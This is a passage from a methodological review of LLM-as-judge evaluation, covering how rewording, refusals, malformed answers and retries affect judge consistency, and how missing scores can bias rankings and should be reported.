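The repeats are needed because evaluators sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of pairs in which the two answers match. The cost of rewording is

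ΔJSS = JSS<sub>para</sub> − JSS<sub>rep</sub>,

where the first term compares two wordings and the second compares a wording with its own repeat. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating every time the prompt was identical, but only 66.8% of the time after rewording, so its ΔJSS was −0.332. The average over evaluators was −0.181 for coherence and between −0.034 and −0.057 for the other tasks. Most of these changes were from one valid verdict to another.

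Invalid answers were much less evenly spread across models and tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 gave none on any task. Gemma 4 31B gave none on three tasks but failed on 9.2% of the medical comparisons. One Qwen model failed on 11.4% of the true-or-false statements but only 0.2% of the summaries.

### What rewording did to Claude's refusals

Only two of the 25 evaluators had any provider refusals. Both were Claude models, and the refusals occurred only on the medical comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the calls and Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. Haiku 4.5 received the same prompts and declined none.

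Among the calls Sonnet did not decline, 32.7% produced malformed answers with one set of wordings and 12.2% with the other.

Combined with the totals for all 1,000 calls (583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers), those two rates are enough to work out the counts for each set of 500. The only whole numbers that fit are these:

| | First set of wordings | Second set of wordings |
|---|---|---|
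| Verdicts | 251 | 332 |
| Malformed answers | 122 | 46 |
| Refusals | 127 | 122 |

The wording greatly changed the rate of malformed answers but had almost no effect on refusals. This would make sense if the refusals came from a safety classifier triggered by the medical text, which was the same in both sets.

The paper suggests that the malformed rates differ because two of the five instructions for this task don't limit the answer to a single letter. One ends with "Answer A or B", for instance, where another has "Answer A or B only". But each set mixes several instructions, and different items received different pairs of instructions, so the study can't show which wording caused the failures. All the instructions come before the text to be graded, and none has a closing cue such as "Score:", so JudgeSense can't show whether adding one would help.

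Malformed answers can make an evaluator look inconsistent. Sonnet's verdicts on identical prompts matched 68.5% of the time in one set and 89.3% in the other. The study counts a malformed answer as a disagreement, so an evaluator that never changed a verdict but gave malformed answers on the same items each time would score about 67% and 88%. Sonnet's apparent inconsistency on this task may be almost entirely a formatting problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise decline to treat Sonnet's ΔJSS of −0.158 as an effect of wording on judgement.

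### The refusal discordance rate

Rewording a prompt could change which items an evaluator refuses without changing its refusal rate. If an evaluator refuses 25 of 100 items under each wording, it could be refusing the same 25 both times or two entirely different sets.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' refusal discordance rate (RDR) distinguishes the two cases. It is the number of pairs in which the evaluator refused exactly one wording, divided by the number of pairs. In the example, the RDR is 0% if the items are the same and 50% if they are all different. If *c* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator refused both wordings, the overall refusal rate is

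*r* = *c* + RDR/2.

The study's worst-case bounds leave 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs undecided, which allows an estimate of its RDR. If these are the pairs with at least one refusal, Sonnet's 249 refusals came from 119 pairs it refused twice and 11 it refused once, giving an RDR of 2.2%. If Sonnet had refused calls at random at the same overall rate, the RDR would have been about 37%. Its refusals therefore depended almost entirely on the query and the passages.

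Wording may not explain even the 11 mixed pairs, because Sonnet might also refuse only one of two identical calls. Calculating the rate of mixed pairs among the repeated prompts would show how many to expect by chance.

### Different criteria, same format instruction

Changing the grading criteria can affect the format of the answers even when the format instruction stays the same. The evidence comes from *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether evaluators recognise two identical texts as a tie.

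The team compared two sets of criteria on 102 items. Under the neutral criteria, the evaluator should pick the better response, or call a tie if the two are about equally good. Under the strict criteria, it should choose A or B only if one response has a material advantage. Both sets end with the same instruction to return one JSON object and nothing else. The evaluator received every item three times under each set of criteria: once with two identical responses, and twice with two different responses, once in each order.

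Devstral Small 2, which the team ran locally in a compressed version, gave 188 invalid answers out of 306 (61%) under the neutral criteria and 23 out of 306 (8%) under the strict ones. In all 211 cases, the model had wrapped the JSON in Markdown code fences (rows of backticks around a code block). A parser that removed the fences could have read these answers, but the team had set its rules in advance and didn't change them.

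Chance can't explain the difference. In just one of the two orders, 85 of the 102 items failed under the neutral criteria. At most 23 items failed under the strict criteria, so at least 62 failed only under the neutral ones.

The pattern of failures hints at a cause:

| Responses being compared | Invalid, neutral criteria | Invalid, strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 22 of 102 | 0 of 102 |
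| Different, either order | 166 of 204 | 23 of 204 |

Failures were rare when the responses were identical or the criteria were strict, which is when a tie is most likely. Devstral may have tended to add fences when it chose A or B and leave them out when it called a tie, so that the criteria changed the format by changing the verdict. This is a guess, and outsiders can't test it because the public records leave out the text of the answers.

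Usami and colleagues sent the same messages to other evaluators and got almost no invalid answers. All 1,224 answers from Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b were valid, and Qwen2.5-32B gave one invalid answer in 612.

### Letters or words

Researchers also have to choose what the evaluator should write as its verdict. A single letter is easy to parse, while a word such as "SUPPORTS" has an obvious meaning. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two using 470,400 answers from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

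The models had to decide whether evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. The FEVER and FEVEROUS datasets use evidence from Wikipedia, including tables in FEVEROUS, while the SciFact dataset uses abstracts of scientific papers. In one format the model had to answer A, B or C, and in the other it had to copy the dataset's label exactly. Any extra text made the answer invalid, and answers could be at most 16 tokens long.

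Qwen gave only 43 invalid answers out of 235,200, all of them in the letter format. Llama failed much more often. Each cell below shows the rate for letters first, then the rate for words.

| Dataset | Groups with an invalid answer | Single answers, strict parser | Single answers, tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 6.52% / 8.25% | 4.3% / 5.2% | 2.8% / 1.7% |
| FEVEROUS | 13.97% / 8.16% | 9.3% / 5.0% | 6.9% / 1.7% |
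| SciFact | 2.36% / 14.89% | 0.6% / 3.9% | 0.1% / 0.6% |

(The single-answer rates are calculated from the published counts.)

Letters caused more failures on FEVEROUS and words caused more on SciFact, with the same model and parser. The datasets differ in both evidence and labels. SciFact's "NOT_ENOUGH_INFO", for instance, has underscores where the other two have spaces. The study can't show which difference caused the reversal.

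The first column exaggerates the problem on SciFact because one bad answer marks a whole group as failed, and SciFact groups contain six answers while groups in the other two datasets contain two. With words, SciFact has the highest failure rate per group, but FEVER has the highest per answer.

The choice of parser can change which format looks better. Many of Llama's invalid answers began with a correct label, then explained it until the token limit cut them off. Chen and Li's tolerant parser accepts such answers if the label is clear. On FEVER, word labels did slightly worse than letter labels with the strict parser but better with the tolerant one.

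A valid letter may also be a poor indicator of the model's conclusion. In a small check, Chen and Li changed which letter stood for which label. On FEVER, Qwen's verdict stayed the same in 84.8% of cases, and Llama's in only 52.7%. An evaluator that favours one letter could produce no invalid outputs and still give unreliable verdicts.

### Longer prompts can trade one failure for another

More detailed prompts don't reliably reduce invalid answers. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, several models, especially Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to grade harmful material, most often with the basic prompt. But most of the formatting errors described earlier occurred with the most elaborate prompt, although commercial models handled it well. The undefined verdict "somewhat_similar" appeared only with the two longer prompts.

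Perhaps the longer prompts reduced refusals by making it clearer that the task was to assess the material, but gave weaker models more instructions to keep track of. When asked to review its own first verdicts, Qwen2.5 7B made many more formatting errors on the datasets with the longest items, which fits this explanation.

A researcher who changes a prompt to prevent refusals should count formatting errors separately, because they could replace refusals without changing the total number of failures.

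### How many answers a prompt test needs

Since results carry over so poorly, researchers have to compare wordings on their own evaluator and task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed for each prompt is about

*n* = 7.84 [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

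Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 answers per prompt, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. A few dozen answers would have been enough to notice Devstral's fences. So a small pilot can catch a prompt that fails badly, but it can't rank prompts that all work fairly well.

The formula assumes separate, independent answers. Testing both prompts on the same items usually requires fewer answers, while drawing many items from a few source texts requires more.

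### System prompts and roles

Few experiments change only the system prompt, or only the role given to the evaluator, and then count invalid grades. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 comparison, the run with a system prompt seems to have had two failed answers out of 1,600, which is too few to show an effect.

The Devstral result may be the best available evidence on how system prompts affect the failure rate. Usami and colleagues' user message contains only the request and the two responses, so the criteria were apparently in the system prompt. If so, changing the system prompt alone cut the failure rate from 61% to 8%. But it was the grading criteria that changed, so the result doesn't show how a role such as "You are a human annotator" would affect the rate.

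Giving a model a persona can affect refusals in other tasks. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), language models wrote replies to hateful posts. On one dataset, a Cohere model refused 0.9% of the time with no persona, 0.05% with the persona of a non-governmental organisation, and 0.1% with a version of that persona that added emotional guidance. The other models never refused. A rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000, so the comparison may be based on only a few refusals.

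Cohere's model was particularly sensitive to explicit insults, and it often responded to one as if it were the victim instead of arguing against the post. A persona might help by making it clear that the model should respond as an outsider. An evaluator grading offensive text could benefit in the same way, but its task is different, so the effect may not carry over.

The design of *Jury Duty* could provide a more direct test. Its prompts have a question, an instruction to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5, and an optional persona. Six models each rated 626 items under ten versions of the prompt. Comparing the first replies with and without the persona would show whether it affects the failure rate. The final ratings can't show this because retries replace malformed replies.

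The placement of the task prompt may also matter. Su and colleagues tested how models handle stray instructions, and an 8-billion-parameter model passed slightly more often when the task was in the system prompt than when it was in the same message as the text. A system prompt may help a model distinguish the task from the text, which could prevent it from following instructions in the text it is grading. However, the test mixed grading with many other tasks.

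The software around the model can also change the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, a program that normally runs a model on longer tasks and often adds its own instructions. Called directly, Haiku gave malformed answers on 1.0% of the medical comparisons and 3.1% of the chatbot comparisons. Through the harness, every answer was readable, although the team had to resend one batch of fifty because eight answers were missing. But Haiku's agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The harness also sent items in batches and didn't let the team set the temperature, so the added instructions may not have caused either change.

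A proper test of roles would give an evaluator the same items with no role, with a human role and with a plain description such as "You are a grading program". It would test each role in the system prompt and, separately, in the user's message. The human role is the most interesting for refusals because the 2023 disclaimers began "As an AI language model". If the human role provoked these disclaimers, they should be more common with it than in the other two conditions. Repeating every prompt unchanged would show how much of the difference was noise.

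## What happens to results when scores are missing

An invalid output leaves a missing score, which a researcher has to handle before calculating an average. Many programs drop missing scores, but this can reverse a ranking even when every remaining score is correct.

### How dropping scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer the same 100 questions, and an evaluator rates each answer from 1 to 5. Ninety questions are ordinary and ten are sensitive. A's ordinary answers average 4.0, but each of its sensitive answers deserves a 2. Its true average is therefore

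(90 × 4.0 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 3.8.

B's true average is 3.9, so B is slightly better. Suppose the evaluator grades all of B's answers but refuses to grade A's ten sensitive ones, perhaps because they contain details that trigger a safety classifier. If the program drops those ten, A's average rises to 4.0, above B's.

In general, if a share *m* of the scores is missing, dropping them raises the average by

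*m* × (average of the scores kept − average of the missing scores).

For A, this is 0.1 × (4.0 − 2) = 0.2. The researcher knows *m* but not the average of the missing scores, and the size of the error depends on why they are missing.

### Missing at random, and not at random

Scores are missing completely at random when the reason they are missing is unrelated to the texts being judged. Bellibatlu and colleagues came close to this when their API credit ran out partway through one task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged only 44 of 260 pairs of chatbot answers, and Opus 4.7 had judged 170. When the credit ran out didn't depend on the quality of the answers, so the main effect was a smaller sample. The team published no ΔJSS for either evaluator on this task because both fell below its minimum of 100 items.

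The term "missing at random" has a looser meaning. The loss may depend on something the researcher has recorded, such as the topic, but within each topic it must be unrelated to the score. If *R* marks whether a score is present, *X* is the topic and *Y* is the score, the condition is

*P*(*R* | *X*, *Y*) = *P*(*R* | *X*).

Suppose the evaluator had refused only five of A's sensitive answers, regardless of their quality. The other five would still have averaged 2, so the researcher could have recovered the true 3.8 by averaging each topic separately and giving the sensitive one its proper weight of 10%. This correction is impossible in the original example because no sensitive scores remain.

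Scores are missing not at random when the chance that a score is missing depends on what it would have been, even within a topic. An evaluator that tends to write a harsh critique in place of a low number will lose more low scores than high ones. Researchers can't detect this from the remaining scores, because the evidence is in the missing ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the scores lost to refusals on their medical passages are not missing at random.

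### Worst-case bounds

A researcher can calculate the range of possible averages without knowing anything about the missing scores. If all ten of A's missing scores were 1, its average would be (360 + 10) / 100 = 3.7. If all ten were 5, it would be (360 + 50) / 100 = 4.1. B's average of 3.9 lies between these bounds, so the ranking is undetermined. A is ahead only if its missing scores average more than 3.

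For a scale from *L* to *U*, with an average of *ȳ* among the scores kept, the bounds are

(1 − *m*)*ȳ* + *mL* and (1 − *m*)*ȳ* + *mU*.

The upper and lower bounds are *m*(*U* − *L*) apart, or 4*m* on a scale from 1 to 5. They hold regardless of why the scores are missing, as long as the other scores are right.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated such bounds for Sonnet 4.5 on the medical comparisons, where they measured how often its answers to two wordings of a prompt matched. Of 500 pairs, 243 matched and 130 were undecided. The true match rate could be anywhere from 0.486 (243/500), if none of the undecided pairs would have matched, to 0.746 (373/500), if all of them would have. Rewording the prompt might therefore change Sonnet's answer on anywhere from about a quarter to about half of the pairs.

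The paper's main table gives a rate of 0.584 for the same task. With the 130 undecided pairs removed, that is 216 matches in 370, not 243. Perhaps one calculation counts two malformed answers as a match and the other counts them as a disagreement. With 216 matches, the bounds would be 0.432 and 0.692. So even bounds that allow for refusals can depend on how the researcher counts malformed answers.

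The team also compared the three Claude models on only the 187 of 250 medical items that all three had answered under both wordings. The restriction changed the estimated effect of rewording by at most 0.008 for any model. This is a good answer to the objection that the models had been compared on different items, but it provides no information about the 63 items left out.

People can narrow the bounds by grading the unscored texts. Grading 17 unscored summaries would cost about 64 cents at the rate Gao and colleagues estimated for human grading.

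### Is 1% negligible?

Gao and colleagues seem to have lost the scores for 17 of 1,600 summaries (1.06%) when they used their prompt with numbered steps. The effect on the ranking depends on how those 17 summaries were distributed among the 16 systems.

| | Spread as evenly as possible | All in one system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall invalid rate | 1.06% | 1.06% |
| Most scores lost by one system | 2 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
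| Widest bounds on a system's average | 0.08 points | 0.68 points |

If the missing scores were spread evenly across systems, only systems with nearly equal averages could change rank. If all 17 belonged to one system whose other scores averaged 3.0, its true average could be anywhere from 2.66 to 3.34. Missing scores can also be concentrated in one category. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, for example, Claude left two of six safety questions ungraded.

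Usami and colleagues set a limit of 1% invalid outputs before testing their evaluators, which allowed six in each evaluator's 612 calls. They also required evidence that false preferences occurred in less than 5% of comparisons between identical texts, and they counted an invalid answer in these comparisons as a false preference. If all six invalid outputs fell among the 102 comparisons of identical texts under one set of criteria, they alone would bring the false-preference rate there to 5.9%. An evaluator could therefore meet the overall limit on invalid outputs and still fail the false-preference requirement.

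Losing 1% of scores also matters more when the measured outcome is rare. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent chatbots the same safety prompts many times and used GPT-4o-mini to label the replies. It labelled 5.36% of Gemma 3N E4B's replies and 1.26% of GPT-OSS 20B's as harmful, a ratio of 4.25. If the evaluator had failed to label 1% of each model's replies, all harmless, and the program had counted them as harmful, the rates would have been 6.36% and 2.26%, and the ratio would have fallen to 2.8.

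### What each rule assumes

Every way of handling an invalid output involves an assumption about the missing score.

| Rule | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Drop the item | The missing scores have the same average as the others |
| Score it as a failure | The candidate text deserves the lowest score |
| Count it as a disagreement | The evaluator would have contradicted its other answer |
| Retry until a score is readable | Whether an answer is readable has nothing to do with the score |
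| Ask for a corrected format | The evaluator had already reached a verdict |
| Use another evaluator | Both evaluators use the scale in the same way |

Scoring A's missing answers as 1 gives A an average of 3.7. This correctly puts B ahead but doubles the gap between them. Replacing each missing score with a random one from 1 to 5, much as Bavaresco and colleagues did with labels, gives A an expected average of 3.9, which ties it with B.

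Scoring an invalid output as a failure stops a chatbot from gaining by producing answers that the evaluator won't grade. But it also penalises a good answer when the invalid output is the evaluator's fault. Broadwater used this rule, storing an unreadable label as "unknown" and counting it as a failure by the chatbot. The rule made no difference there, because none of the 72,620 labels was "unknown".

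The rule is fairer when the evaluator itself is being tested. Usami and colleagues count an invalid answer as a failure by the evaluator. They also give it a separate cost in a formula for choosing between evaluators. For comparisons in which one answer is better, the expected loss is

λ<sub>W</sub>*P*(wrong) + λ<sub>T</sub>*P*(tie) + λ<sub>I</sub>*P*(invalid),

where each λ is the cost of that outcome. They set the cost of a wrong choice at 1 and try both 1 and 5 for an invalid answer. Someone who can easily pass failed items to a person might choose a lower cost, while someone whose program stops at every failure might choose a higher one.

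Studies of consistency can count invalid outputs as disagreements. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this with malformed answers, but they remove provider refusals because the provider stopped the call before the evaluator reached a judgement. They considered treating refusal as a third label but rejected the idea because an evaluator that refused everything would then look perfectly consistent.

This rule is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how an evaluator declines. Two evaluators could each give matching verdicts on 75 of 100 pairs and decline both versions of the other 25. If the first declines in words, its answers count as malformed and its consistency is 0.75. If the second declines through a provider's flag, those 25 pairs are left out of the calculation and its consistency is 1.00.

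Having a second evaluator score the missing items can work well if it grades like the first. In the example, the second evaluator would wrongly put A ahead if it rated the ten sensitive answers more than a point too high on average. To check for this, a researcher can have it regrade some items that the first one scored. The best items are similar to the missing ones, because an evaluator may be stricter on sensitive material than on ordinary material.

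### How retries can favour certain scores

Retrying the same evaluator until it gives a readable answer fills in the missing scores, but it biases the results toward scores that the evaluator is more likely to write in a readable form.

Suppose an evaluator grades the same mediocre summary 100 times. It decides on a score of 2 in half the runs and 4 in the other half, so its average judgement is 3. When it decides on 2, it usually writes a critique with no number, so the parser can read only 20% of these answers, compared with 80% when it decides on 4. First attempts therefore produce ten readable 2s, forty readable 4s and fifty invalid outputs.

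Dropping the invalid outputs gives an average of 3.6. Retrying them produces 2s and 4s in the same proportions, so after enough retries there are twenty 2s and eighty 4s. The average is still 3.6, and the bias is as large as before even though the invalid rate is now zero.

In symbols, if the evaluator settles on score *s* with probability *p*(*s*), and the parser can read that answer with probability *r*(*s*), the probability of storing *s* is

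*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)*r*(*s*) / Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*t*)*r*(*t*).

Retries cause no bias of this kind if *r* is the same for every score, but there is some reason to doubt that it always is. For instance, if Devstral Small 2 did add code fences mainly when it chose A or B, retrying until an answer had no fences would have produced too many ties. Kocmi and Federmann's method of raising the temperature with each retry could change the results further, because *p* and *r* may both depend on temperature.

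A researcher can check for this bias by saving every attempt and comparing scores from first attempts and retries. But items that needed a retry may also be worse or harder to grade, so the fairest test is to run a sample of items many times and have a person read the failed answers.

### Asking the evaluator to correct itself

A correction request gives the evaluator a chance to restate its verdict in a readable form. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) used one in a study of whether language models can predict how an evaluator will grade their answers. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers of 11 models to each question as "great", "ok" or "bad". If the parser couldn't read an evaluation, the program asked Llama once for a correction. The paper describes the remaining failures as negligible but gives no count.

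All 11 grades came in a single answer, so one formatting error could make them all unreadable, and one correction could change them all. The paper doesn't report how many grades came from corrections or whether they differed from the rest.

The study used a similar request when a model's prediction of its own grade was unreadable. The request lists the three allowed words and asks for only one. This should work well after an answer like "I would call this great overall", because that answer already contains a verdict. After a refusal or a rewrite, the model has no verdict to restate, so it has to make a new judgement under the same pressure to choose as with an enforced format.

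Researchers can test a correction prompt by sending it after some answers that were already readable. If the grades change, the prompt affects more than the format. Researchers should also include the failed answer in the request, so that the evaluator can restate its verdict instead of grading the text again.

### When an evaluator labels long answers as empty

A missing judgement can also end up in the data as an ordinary label. This happened in a side experiment in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026), which measured how often chatbots refuse requests about biological research. Three evaluators labelled each reply as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or "non_responsive", which was for replies that were off topic, cut off or without substance.

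The side experiment tested how system prompts affected refusals by five chatbots. Two of the three original evaluators were unavailable, so the team replaced them. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, returned "non_responsive" for 1,335 of 2,298 replies (58.1%). The other two evaluators did so for 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. The team inspected the affected replies and found substantial content, including long technical answers.

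The team had been counting "non_responsive" as a refusal. For this experiment only, it changed the measure to count just direct and indirect refusals. The change reversed one result, for the chatbot DeepSeek R1:

| How "non_responsive" counts | Refusals with no system prompt | Refusals when told to refuse if in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| As a refusal | 93.3% | 77.2% |
| As not a refusal | 15.0% | 31.1% |

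Telling R1 to refuse doubtful requests appeared to make it refuse less under the old measure, but doubled its refusals under the new one. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the first result was an artefact of the evaluators' failures.

That is probably right, but the new measure keeps all 180 replies in each denominator, so it assumes that R1 didn't refuse in any of the "non_responsive" replies. If the other labels are correct, the two rows of the table give worst-case bounds on R1's refusal rate, which was between 15.0% and 93.3% with no system prompt and between 31.1% and 77.2% with the cautious one. These ranges overlap, so the labels alone can't show which prompt led to more refusals. The team's inspection suggests that the lower figures are closer to the truth, though the paper doesn't say how many replies the team read. Regrading the "non_responsive" replies with a different evaluator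 would be a better test.

Palmyra also can't have caused the problem alone, because the evaluators decided the final label by majority vote. Palmyra's label could become the final one only if a second evaluator agreed with it or all three chose different labels. In a three-way split, the program kept the most restrictive label, and it ranked "non_responsive" as more restrictive than a direct refusal. If Palmyra returned "non_responsive" while the others chose compliance and partial compliance, the old measure would have recorded a refusal, even though two of the three evaluators thought the chatbot had at least partly complied.

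The usual invalid rate might have missed all of this, because "non_responsive" was an allowed label. The paper calls the problem both a classifier failure and a parse failure, so it is unclear whether Palmyra returned the label itself or the program assigned it when it couldn't parse Palmyra's answer. A separate label for evaluator failures would have removed the ambiguity.

The paper also defines its main refusal measure in three ways. The choice of definition makes little difference overall but a large difference for some chatbots. The table shows the rates under each definition, calculated from the published shares of each label.

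| Labels counted as refusal | All models and prompts | GPT-5.4 Mini, highest-risk prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal and "non_responsive" | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Direct and indirect refusal | 30.2% | 42.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 45.9% |

### Changing the rules after seeing the answers

Usami and colleagues did not repair Devstral's fenced answers, and 34.5% of its answers were invalid. Their limit was 1%, so they reported no accuracy figures for it. They also excluded another evaluator, gpt-oss-20b, because 33 of its 612 answers were invalid, even though it chose the better response in 98% of the comparisons under the neutral criteria.

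Removing code fences is a sensible rule, and Broadwater's parser applies it to every answer as part of a stated procedure. But a researcher who adds the rule after seeing the failures can choose which evaluators to repair and stop when the results look right. Biskupski and Kleber seem to have repaired selectively in this way when they loosened their parser for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Devstral's case, the repair would probably have turned an evaluator that failed the limit by a wide margin into one with no invalid answers.

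Making no repairs also has a drawback, because someone choosing an evaluator for practical use would want to know how accurate Devstral is once a short piece of code has removed the fences. The best compromise is to report results under the original rules first, then results with the same repair applied to every evaluator. Readers can then see both how well each model follows instructions and how well it grades.

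A rule declared in advance can still hide failures if it accepts malformed outputs. When Broadwater's parser can't read the JSON, it searches the text for one of the allowed labels. The absence of "unknown" labels therefore shows only that the parser always found a label to store, and GPT-4o-mini may not always have followed the format. The paper doesn't report how many labels came from this search. A careless search could also mistake "mixed_gibberish_harmful" for "harmful", because both are allowed labels and the first contains the second.

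### What to report

Researchers should at least report how many failures of each type occurred for every system and category, and the rule they applied to each type. This table shows both for the two chatbots in the example, with an invented breakdown of the ten failures.

| System and category | Requests | Verdicts | Provider refusals | Verbal refusals | Rewrites | Average of verdicts | Worst-case bounds |
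|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A, sensitive | 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | none | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| A, all | 100 | 90 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 to 4.1 |
| B, ordinary | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| B, sensitive | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| B, all | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A real table would also need columns for continuations and other malformed answers. If nobody has read the failed answers, the researcher should group everything except provider refusals under "malformed" instead of guessing how each one failed.

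In the accompanying text, researchers should state when they chose each rule and how many scores came from retries, corrections or a second evaluator. They should also explain how the program settles ties when several evaluators score each item. If the results change under another reasonable rule, the researchers should report both versions in the paper.

The program should match each score to its item by an identifier, not by its position in a list. Otherwise, if a batch comes back with answers missing, like the one that Bellibatlu and colleagues had to resend, the program will assign every score after the first gap to the wrong item.

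Publishing the raw answers lets other people apply a different rule. Bellibatlu and colleagues released all 31,194 call records. Weidener and colleagues released the figures under both refusal measures, so readers can check how much the change affected each chatbot.
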